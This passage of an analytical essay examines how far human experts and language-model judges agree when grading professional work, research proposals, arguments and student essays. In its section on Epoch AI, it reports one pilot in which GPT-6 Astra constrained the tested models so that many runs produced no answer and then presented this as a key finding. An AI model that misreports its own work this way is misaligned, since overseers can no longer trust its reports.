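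Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The results by file type fit this pattern, with GPT-5 having the highest win rate on plain-text deliverables and Claude on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. But plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so appearance may not fully explain the difference.

Each comparison got only one label, so the categories can't show how much each quality affected a verdict. If a financial model contained a wrong total and its charts ran off the page, only one of the two faults was counted. The reason a grader writes down also isn't always what decided the verdict. Graders could give separate verdicts on correctness and presentation before the overall one. This would add little time after an hour of reading, though a halo effect could still make the separate verdicts resemble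 each other.

Better evidence on polish comes from changing how the work looks and having people grade it again. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files to images, inspect every page and fix any problems. The prompt eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of the PDFs it generated, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points, more than half of the 8.6-point gap between it and Claude Opus 4.1.

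The 5 points shouldn't all be attributed to polish, because the prompt also asked GPT-5 to check that its work was correct and complete, and to be comprehensive without being verbose. And graders have good reason to mark down a slide with text running off its edge, since a client would have to fix it.

GDPval can't show whether experts prefer a longer or better-looking report when the content is no better, because the prompt changed content, length and appearance together. Testing this would require two versions of the same report that differ only in length or layout, with different graders comparing each version to the same human deliverable. Farrow and colleagues similarly inserted a single error into medical answers and changed nothing else. Without such a test, a model's win rate could rise because its layout improved, and readers might mistake this for better analysis.

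### Grading the losses again

A win rate also counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one the same. Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals rate GPT-5's losing deliverables, and the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In the remaining 23%, the new grader disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's work.

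Ordinary disagreement between graders can explain why a second grading reversed 23% of GPT-5's losses, so the reversals are no reason to raise its win rate. Counting them as wins would raise the rate from 39% to about 53%, but the researchers had only the losses graded again. If graders agree 71% of the time and ties are ignored, about 29 pairs of verdicts in 100 conflict. In half of those, the first grader preferred the human's work. In every 100 comparisons, a second grader would therefore reverse about 24% of the 61 losses, close to the observed 23%. The second grader would also reverse the same number of wins, or about 37% of the 39, leaving the win rate where it was. Donoghue and Sgammato's false alarm about drift has the same cause, since many fails become passes when graders rescore mostly fails.

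The second round is more useful for measuring the work against a fixed standard. If 29% of the losing deliverables were unfit for use and none of the winning ones were, then about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit and roughly 82% were usable, although graders preferred only 39% to the human's. A company deciding whether to let GPT-5 write first drafts would probably care more about the 82%, and one deciding whether to replace an experienced employee would probably care more about the 39%, but both would want to know about the catastrophic 3%.

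### Epoch AI's employee standard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, grades models against a fixed standard, which is what it expects of its own staff. It began with a small test, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho picked tasks from his own work, had AI agents try them and judged the results himself. The agents failed every task. Ho knew what good work would look like, but because he was the only judge, we can't tell how much of the verdict was his own taste.

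Epoch AI expanded the exercise in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help.

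In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score each model by the share of rubric items its work met, using the items on which Epoch AI would evaluate a human employee. A score of 100% means that the organisation could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, which Hong and colleagues regard as failure because a manager would reject or send back all of that work. The score could also overstate the models' ability if they met the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the tested models' output length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as a key finding about those models.

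In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, again grading by hand. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard.

The October summary doesn't identify who applied the rubrics or report how much graders agreed. If one person graded every model, that person's strictness would not change the gaps between models, but a preference for one model's style could. A gap between two models could therefore mean that one does better work, or that a few graders on a few tasks preferred its style. Having a second person grade a sample of the work without knowing which model produced it would help show which explanation is right.

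Requiring work to meet every item also makes the result very sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and a grader wrongly fails good work on 3% of them, independently. Flawless work would then get full marks only 54% of the time (0.97 to the power of 20). Experts may also fall short of their own lists, as the physicians in Zheng and colleagues' study did when their answers met only about 10 of 30 criteria. The October summary reports no rubric scores for employees' work, so it's hard to tell whether 100% describes what staff usually produce or what they aim for.

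Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is sensible for an organisation that wants to know what it still can't automate. But if tasks are removed once models can do them, models will keep failing the ones that remain, so the average score can't be used to measure progress unless the old tasks still count towards it.

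One of the graphic design tasks is a small counterexample to the idea that experts reward more content. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the organisation's style but still produced a graph so full of information that it failed to communicate. An Epoch AI designer given the same assignment made a clean, simple chart, and Hong and colleagues preferred it. But they knew who had made each chart, and house style was part of what they wanted.

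## Safety researchers judging AI-written research proposals: TASTE

The graders in GDPval and at Epoch AI judged finished work. A research proposal is harder to judge, because its value depends on experiments that nobody has run yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI safety researchers, who try to prevent advanced AI systems from causing harm, agree about such proposals. It also tests whether language models can predict the researchers' preferences. A model that could do this might take over some of the work of choosing what to study.

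### How the researchers graded the proposals

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues gave it 93 proposals by human researchers for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and had it work out a question that might have led to each. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions score well in tests but fail against new attacks in real use. The model then wrote 80 proposals per question, and several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three. Across 45 questions, this left 135 proposals of under 300 words, each setting out a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach.

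Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety graded the proposals, with four grading each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and separate scores for its general direction and its approach. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong.

The rubric defined the overall score by who might have written the proposal. A 1 meant a typical language model's idea, a 3 meant something a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 meant the work of an experienced, full-time researcher. Two graders can apply this scale the same way only if they have similar fellows in mind.

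Each researcher spent 90 minutes alone on a batch of 15 proposals, then an hour discussing disagreements with one of the other three graders, and then revised their scores. That comes to about ten minutes per proposal, whereas GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on one comparison.

The other two graders held a separate discussion, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of what they call "held-out" researchers, two people who had played no part in forming those preferences. This is a stricter test than checking whether two people agree after talking to each other, since they may agree out of politeness.

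### Agreement before and after discussion

If a researcher gave one proposal a higher overall score than another, Baig and colleagues counted this as a preference. Agreement is the share of comparisons in which the researcher and a held-out colleague preferred the same proposal, leaving out ties. Two people who chose at random would agree half the time, however severe they were, so kappa is simple to calculate:

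kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

The following figures are for proposals that answer the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' initial agreement of 53% gives a kappa of 0.06, compared with 0.36 to 0.38 for the HealthBench physicians and roughly 0.34 to 0.42 for GDPval's professionals. The kappa may be lower partly because the proposals were similar in quality. The selection process had removed most of the weak ones, and 72% of all scores were a 2 or a 3.

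Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49% across all judgements, a change small enough to be due to chance. Agreement rose only where researchers reported strong confidence, and the improvement from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues report comes from discussion and the confidence filter together.

How much of those 15 points came from discussion is unclear. The 68% is based on 58 comparisons and the 59% on 70, so each has a standard error of about 6 points, and the 9-point gap is only about one standard error of the difference. Baig and colleagues also tried averaging each confident researcher's first scores with their partner's. This gave 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging, so they conclude that discussion adds something that averaging doesn't. But when graders agree this weakly, averaging two people's scores should raise agreement with a third by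 only about two points, which is too small for a test of this size to detect.

The better evidence that discussion improves agreement comes from comparing proposals that answer different questions. There are many more such pairs, but often no single held-out researcher had graded both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one held-out researcher's score for each proposal and treated the higher score as the preference. When a confident researcher's scores for two proposals were at least two points apart, agreement was 59% before discussion and 79% after. These comparisons reuse a small number of scores many times, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

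Discussion might improve confident judgements without changing anyone's opinion of a proposal. A researcher who hears a colleague's good reasons for disagreeing may lower their confidence from strong to medium, which moves a contested case out of the strong group. The falls in the weak and medium rows fit this explanation but could also be chance.

### Why filtering raises agreement

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher had reported strong confidence about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. These filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs made from 50 proposals, and held-out researchers agreed with its answers 77% of the time.

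A filter of this type can raise agreement without making any grader better. Suppose two experts judge 100 pairs of proposals. Twenty pairs have a clear winner, and the experts agree on these 90% of the time. The other 80 are so close that the experts agree only by chance, or 50% of the time. Overall agreement is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. If a filter keeps 15 of the clear pairs and only 10 of the close ones, agreement rises to (15 × 90% + 10 × 50%) / 25 = 74%.

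The filter might also have selected better judges, since people may be more confident about subjects they know well, but that can't fully explain the 77% agreement. If every pair has a right answer and researchers make independent errors, two researchers who agree 53% of the time are each right about 62% of the time. Even a judge who was always right would then agree with an ordinary colleague on only about 62% of typical pairs. The held-out researchers weren't filtered by confidence, so to agree 77% of the time they must have found the benchmark's pairs easier than most.

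After discussion, 285 comparisons between proposals for the same question had a preference on both sides. Only 18 of them (6%) met both of the filter's conditions.

A benchmark of agreed cases can show whether a model recognises differences that experienced researchers find clear. A model that fails on them probably shouldn't choose projects unsupervised. But a good score would be little evidence of how well a model judges the other 94% of comparisons, which probably resemble the decisions a selection committee finds hard. The researchers agreed on those about as often as chance would predict, so Baig and colleagues had no expert consensus to score a model against.

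The benchmark also does not represent the ten researchers equally. One researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs and another for 27, while four supplied none. A model could score well by sharing the taste of two people, although the agreement of held-out researchers shows that this taste was not purely personal.

The 77% figure is uncertain. When Baig and colleagues removed the surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule, it ranged from 70% to 82%. It was about 70% on the 52 pairs that don't involve the four most frequent proposals, and 83% on the 50 pairs where a held-out researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues also chose the filter after seeing which combinations of confidence, discussion and score gap gave high agreement, and choosing the best of many conditions tends to inflate the result. Four of the ten researchers graded proposals for 24 more questions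 and agreed much less, but those proposals came from a different process, so this was not an exact replication.

### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, and a language model, Claude Fable 5, summarised the disagreements and sorted 129 of them by main cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What might reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading or discussion |
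| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer proposals |
| One didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A list of related papers |
| They differed on how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | A clearer rubric |
| They expected different empirical results | 23% | Graders who specialise in the subject |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | A rubric that sets the weights |
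| Other reasons | 19% | |

A better rubric could address at most about a quarter of these disagreements, the 5% and the 21% combined. It might not even remove the 5%, since the existing rubric already told researchers to judge the ideas and not how well they answered the question.

The 21% is more promising. The rubric covered novelty, with a penalty for work that a widely circulated paper had already done, but it gave no guidance on how to weigh novelty against tractability (how feasible the project is) or importance. It also invited researchers to put more weight on whichever part of a proposal mattered more in its subfield. Fixed weights would make the scores more alike, but whoever set them would be settling a legitimate difference in values, like the ones between Diederich's schools of readers.

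In one discussion, a researcher liked a proposal to check whether attempts to bypass a model's safety training leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step that she hadn't seen anyone take. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing earlier research. They understood each other's reasons and agreed to disagree, and their rankings hardly changed.

No rubric could remove the 23% that came from different empirical expectations. If one researcher expects a training technique to work on larger models and another doesn't, they will value a study of it differently even if they share every criterion, and only running the experiment would settle who is right. Baig and colleagues recommend giving graders proposals from their own narrow specialities. That might help when one grader knows more than another, but two specialists can still disagree about a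 result that nobody has seen.

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or unfamiliarity with earlier work. Discussion should be good at fixing these, so it is odd that overall agreement with held-out researchers didn't rise. Discussion partners may have moved towards each other without moving towards the other pair. The model may also have misclassified some disagreements, since it assigned each one only one cause and relied on what people said aloud.

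### How the models scored

Nineteen language models judged the 92 pairs. For each pair, a model saw both proposals and the researchers' rubric, then estimated the probability that the researcher whose scores set the benchmark's answer had scored the first proposal higher. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's estimates over both orders of the proposals, because changing the order shifted some models' estimates by up to 25 points.

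Scores ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Fable 5, with an average of 52%. If 19 people had tossed a coin for every pair, their best score would typically have been about 60% and their worst about 40%, so the ranking of the models means very little. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%, ahead of the much stronger Claude Opus 5 at 51%, but Haiku's score fell noticeably when the four most frequent proposals were left out. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models each scored 48%, but a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model prefers worse proposals.

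Fable 5 may be a partial exception. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer. On the 74 pairs in which the two proposals address different questions, it scored 69% when it could see the questions. That is hard to explain by luck, even allowing for the fact that it was the best of 19 models.

On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 got 31% right. Baig and colleagues think models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite the rubric's instruction to ignore this. By another automated classification, this consideration drove 42% of the models' explanations for same-question pairs and 5% for the rest. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, a large effect, but with only 18 pairs it amounts to about three more correct answers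 per model.

Comparing these scores with the human 77% seems unfair, since the researchers could confer and the models couldn't. Without discussion, researchers barely agreed with one another. Baig and colleagues reply that current models already reason before they answer, and that giving a model more time to reason is a more principled test than scripting a conversation between copies of it. They accept that it is fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

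The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Only Fable 5 clearly benefited from more reasoning, and a second model might notice a misreading that the first would repeat however long it reasoned. For a more direct comparison, Baig and colleagues could use the researchers' original scores to calculate how often held-out researchers matched the benchmark's answers *before* their own discussions, then compare that rate with the models' scores.

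### Rating arguments on a numerical scale

Graders may agree more when they judge reasoning that is fully on the page. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, AI safety and voting systems. The questions these texts discuss have no answer key, and philosophers have argued about some of them for centuries. The dataset is based on the idea that people can agree about how good an argument is even if they disagree about its conclusion.

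Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities. The rubric gives the two main ones a meaning in terms of belief. Centrality is how much of the original position would fall if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. For a reader who began by fully accepting the position,

belief after reading the critique = 1 − centrality × strength

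Suppose a text argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z is 75% likely. A critique that completely refutes X lowers Z's probability to 50%, a fall of one-third, so the critique has a centrality of 1/3 and a strength of 1. Two raters can check each other's calculations on this scale, but they can't do that when a score of 3 is defined as an idea that a fellow might mention over lunch.

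The definitions left some ambiguity. If a critique shows that a voting system fails some test but wrongly calls the test essential, one rater may see a weak attack on a central claim and another a strong attack on a minor one. Cooper and colleagues stopped trying to reconcile the separate scores for strength and importance and compared only their product, which is the same either way. Raters also struggled to choose precise scores between about 0.2 and 0.8. They could usually explain a difference between 0.01 and 0.1, but occasionally found no concrete reason for a gap of less than 0.3 in the middle of the scale.

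When raters disagreed widely, they discussed the critique and could add a revised rating. The dataset always keeps the original rating too, so it's possible to measure what discussion changed. In a test on 52 critiques, four people rated everything and two others rated part of the set. They then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours in meetings, and also in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument, never just because others disagreed.

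Cooper and colleagues measured how far each rater's scores were from the group's final average. They combined the gaps on the different qualities, giving half the weight to the overall score.

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
| --- | --- |
| Raters' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Raters' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The final figures show that the group converged, which is weaker evidence than TASTE's. Everyone took part in the same discussion, so no held-out rater could check whether their answers had improved as well as converged.

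Rereading may explain much of the agreement that raters reach after discussion. Emery Cooper, who rated almost the whole dataset, rechecked most of her own test ratings before any discussion. She could also see the best language models' judgements, but felt that they added little. Her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to where the raters ended up, though some of that closeness is automatic because her own final ratings are part of the average. TASTE's researchers had no similar chance to recheck their ratings alone, so part of what Baig and colleagues credit to discussion may come from reading a proposal twice.

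Cooper and colleagues found different causes of disagreement than TASTE did. Their raters mostly disagreed because they interpreted a text differently or had different views on how much detail a critique needs. Large gaps in correctness scores often arose because a rater had misjudged by eye what share of the claims were true, and the raters resolved these easily.

Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One was over a critique of a plan to force every residential district to match a country's ethnic proportions. The critique argued that people have a right to choose where they live. One rater gave it 0.13 overall and another gave it 0.70, because they disagreed about whether anyone who proposed such a plan would already have considered this objection. In another case, the raters differed over how compelling they found an imagined example about freedom.

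Raters agreed on the ranking of critiques far better than TASTE's researchers agreed on the ranking of proposals, but the critiques also varied more in quality. Many model-written critiques were plainly weak, and telling a bad argument from a good one is easier than choosing between two decent research plans. Critiques were probably also easier to judge because a reader can check whether an objection refutes a claim by thinking about it, while nearly a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE depended on the results of future experiments. Language models also did better on critiques. GPT-5 ranked them much better than chance, while the newer models in TASTE mostly did about as well as chance on proposals.

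### Whether the preferred ideas lead to better research

Experts can agree that a proposal is good and still be wrong about the research it leads to. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write research ideas and review both human and AI-written ones without knowing their source. On average, reviewers judged the AI-written ideas significantly more novel and slightly less feasible. The authors acknowledge that even experts find novelty hard to judge.

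In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers, Si, Hashimoto and Yang, tested ideas by having other researchers carry them out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a human or AI-written idea. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which expert reviewers scored blind. On many measures the human ideas now scored higher, reversing the earlier result. The reviewers of the finished papers presumably disagreed with one another too, and a good researcher can rescue a poor idea, so 43 projects can't establish how large the difference is. They do show that a panel's average opinion of a set of proposals can be precise and still misleading.

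Baig and colleagues compared AI-written proposals with proposals by people. The AI-written ones won about half the time, but the graders, who had no discussion stage, also agreed with one another only about half the time. Graders who choose at random will produce a 50% win rate whatever the quality of the work, so this result is almost no evidence of whether the AI-written proposals were as good.

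A small blind trial was a little more informative. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered the best two of 40 AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program. The selectors didn't notice that a model had written them, and ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

Graders' opinions aren't needed where experiments are quick and have a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them choose a series of experiments, which a separate AI program carried out. It measured how much computing a model needs to match the best attempt by a human expert. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). This result is compatible with the poor scores in TASTE, which used earlier models. TasteVal tests how well a model pursues a problem it is given,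 while the researchers in TASTE disagreed about which problems were worth pursuing.

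## Language models as essay graders: a 2026 audit of twelve models

The models in TASTE had little expert consensus to match, because the researchers barely agreed about the proposals. Student essays are a better test of LLM judges, because people have scored thousands of them and measurement specialists have long-established methods for identifying a grader's errors. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied those methods to 12 language models.

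The audit, dated August 2026, used 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, in which graders give up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a 2012 scoring competition, and two trained people had scored each one independently. The models came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each scored every essay three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which scored only the Portuguese essays because Sunkavalli lost access to it before the English ones. The 110,571 model calls cost about $460.

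In the audit, every model scored every essay three times, which no exam board could have its graders do. TestDaF needed the many-facet Rasch model to estimate graders' severity from the essays they happened to share. For the twelve models, the Rasch model and simple averages gave the same order of severity. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any scores.

### Similar correlations, very different severity

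On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human score and the most severe averaged 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. All 12 judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
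| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

Someone who picked the judge with the highest correlation would get Opus 4.6, which takes 147 points off the average essay.

The human scores on ENEM are a weak reference. They come from websites that correct practice essays, with one score per essay and no record of who gave it. The judges may therefore look severe partly because the websites are generous. The gaps between judges don't depend on the human scores, and ASAP has better human scores. On ASAP, the two trained human graders' averages differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. All 11 judges were harsher than the human graders on all four sets of English essays.

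In Sunkavalli's variance components, differences in severity account for about 42% of the disagreement among the judges, close to the 39% among Starch's instructors. Judges' reactions to particular essays and prompts account for 39%, and differences between repeated calls for the other 19%. Severity is therefore a much bigger problem among these judges than among the HealthBench physicians.

Rewording the rubric barely changed how the models ranked by severity in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed the ranking more in English (0.56). An estimate of a model's severity may therefore hold only for one wording of the prompt.

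Judges can also be severe on some essays and lenient on others. On ENEM, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is regression to the mean, which also caused the false alarms when graders rescored old essays. To avoid this problem on ASAP, Sunkavalli sorted essays by one person's scores and compared the judges with the other person's. The judges still squeezed scores towards the middle on two of the four sets, but not on a third, and they did the reverse on a set of long stories.

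### What happens when a model is updated

Human graders drift gradually, but an LLM judge can change its standard in a single update.

| Update | Change in average ENEM score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through the year would see its students' scores fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even if their writing had not changed. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one Amazon platform, so some of the change may come from the software that runs the models rather than the models themselves.

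Quadratic weighted kappa changed along with severity in four of the five updates, and it fell from 0.36 to 0.25 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would be "silent", shifting severity while leaving agreement with people about the same. The result is not very surprising, since weighted kappa counts a difference in severity as disagreement. A team that monitors kappa would notice a large update but wouldn't learn how many points to add back.

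The other failed hypothesis was that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half the essays, removed it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again by weighted kappa. Some judges with adjacent ranks swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029, and random corrections could produce swaps of up to 0.107. The top five judges were only about 0.03 apart on the second half, so the test could not have detected a real reversal among them.

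### Why repeating a call doesn't make a score accurate

Averaging several people's scores cancels some of their errors, but calling the same model again only gives a second score from the same grader. Ignoring errors in the human score, the judge's typical error after k calls is roughly

error² = severity² + (reaction to this essay)² + (variation between calls)² / k

Averaging more calls reduces only the error that comes from variation between calls. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical error with three calls was 243 points. Removing its average severity of 189 points would leave about 153. Across the panel, variation between calls has a standard deviation of about 43 points, or 25 after averaging three calls. If Sonnet 4.6 is typical in this respect, an unlimited number of calls would reduce its error from 243 points to about 242.

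The scores were already very stable across repeated calls. Nine judges reached a self-consistency reliability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Between 38% and 100% of the variation between calls came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Sunkavalli had also predicted that the best judges would agree with a trained person's scores as closely as a second trained person does, but they did so on only one of the four English essay sets.

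In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Averaging the three models' marks was no better than using the best single model at any of the universities. Each model gave almost the same marks when it repeated the task (ICC 0.968 to 0.999), but all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

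The models' shared error was mostly to mark too close to the middle of the range. They scored assignments with a human mark below 50 about 12 points above that mark, and assignments with 70 or more about 12 points below it. These figures overstate the problem, because each assignment had only one human mark and regression to the mean exaggerates errors at both ends. When three models agree with each other but not with the human mark, the human mark may itself be wrong.

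### Halo, measured two ways

Each judge scored all five ENEM competencies in one call, which makes a halo effect more likely. To measure it, Sunkavalli subtracted from each score what the Rasch model predicted from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. If the remainders for a judge's grammar and argument scores are correlated across essays, a general impression of each essay probably influenced both.

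The correlation between residuals averaged 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for trained human graders. The gap was just large enough to pass the margin Sunkavalli had set for calling the models worse. But the models had scored Portuguese essays on ENEM's competencies, while the human graders had scored English essays on different traits.

Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human graders, and the result reversed. On one set, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human graders. On the other, the median judge had 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. No judge's halo exceeded the higher human value on either set.

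This doesn't show that judges have less halo than people. The same two people on the first set had halo close to zero when Sunkavalli analysed human scores alone. In the joint analysis, 11 judges largely determined what counted as an essay's true quality, so a person who sincerely disagreed with them would appear to have more halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and notes that the check came only after the first result was known.

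Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, found that a human rater's overall scores for language learners' essays tracked the reference scores for complexity, logicality and willingness slightly better than the rater's own scores for those qualities did. Language models showed a similar pattern.

### Anchors, monitors and separate calls

Sunkavalli tested three remedies, none of them pre-registered. In the first, the judge scores anchor essays that people have already scored, and its average difference from the human scores is used to correct its scores on every other essay. Without correction, the judges' typical error on ENEM was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

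A simple formula explains why the gain levels off so quickly. If s is the error that remains after a perfect severity correction, then estimating the correction from n anchors gives

typical error = s × √(1 + 1/n)

With s at 159 points, this gives errors of 167, 162 and 160. Even 1,000 anchors would leave an error of 159, because a single correction can't remove a judge's reactions to particular essays. Using the anchors to rescale the scores as well as shift them reduced the error to 154, but that gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Corsi and colleagues found that stretching marks back to the human spread can increase the error. For Claude, a shift alone cut the average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7, but stretching as well raised it to 7.6, although weighted kappa improved.

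The remaining error is large for decisions about individual students. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Correcting Nova Lite's scores with 100 anchors reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite having failed on their human scores, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

Anchors also have to resemble the texts whose scores they are used to correct. When judges gave ENEM essays one overall score instead of five competency scores, severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations, depending on the judge.

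To detect updates, Sunkavalli had the old and new versions of a model score the same 20 essays and tested whether the average difference was zero. Using the same essays cancels out differences in essay quality. The per-essay differences between versions had a standard deviation of between 47 and 104 points. With a standard deviation of 50, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 points, so the test would easily detect a shift of 133 points but could miss one of 19. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5, and the test would nearly always detect the 19-point shift too. The test needs no new human scores, but putting the new version back on the human scale requires the anchors again.

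Finally, Sunkavalli had the judges score each competency in a separate call. Halo fell in five of the six judges tested, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

### The wording and order of the prompt

A model can score essays consistently and still be influenced by irrelevant details, such as how the rubric is numbered. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on a rubric, so that 1 instead of 5 meant excellent, and converted the scores back afterwards. On news summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it was given the original prompt again, but only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86% and 82%. Gemma was the more consistent judge but was also more influenced by the numbering. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and dataset, reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than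 two percentage points beyond the judge's normal inconsistency.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, changed the order of the rubric's five score levels. If order made no difference, a judge would choose each position 20% of the time on average. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Across the judges, reordering the levels changed which of several competing texts scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Repeated calls do help with this bias, because each call can use a different random order. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

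Corsi and colleagues tested 27 prompts with different combinations of rubric, guidance and scoring method, and each model did best with a different one. Including the university's full rubric didn't improve any model's accuracy, and it made Gemini less accurate by 1.3 marks.

### RAND's comparison of simple and complex prompts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways of getting a model to score open-ended answers. The simplest put the whole rubric and the answer in one prompt. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were, on average, from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale. A dash means the method was not used on that dataset.

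| Method | Student essays | Biology answers | Logs of AI agents ordering DNA | Replies to harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| Required items checked one by one | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Rubric split into weighted subcriteria | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Prompt tuned automatically | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

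The single prompt performed clearly better on the last two datasets, but most of the differences on the essays and biology answers were within the margin of error. The report's headline figure, an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baselines', provides little evidence about prompt design, because the baselines were weaker models using the same simple prompt.

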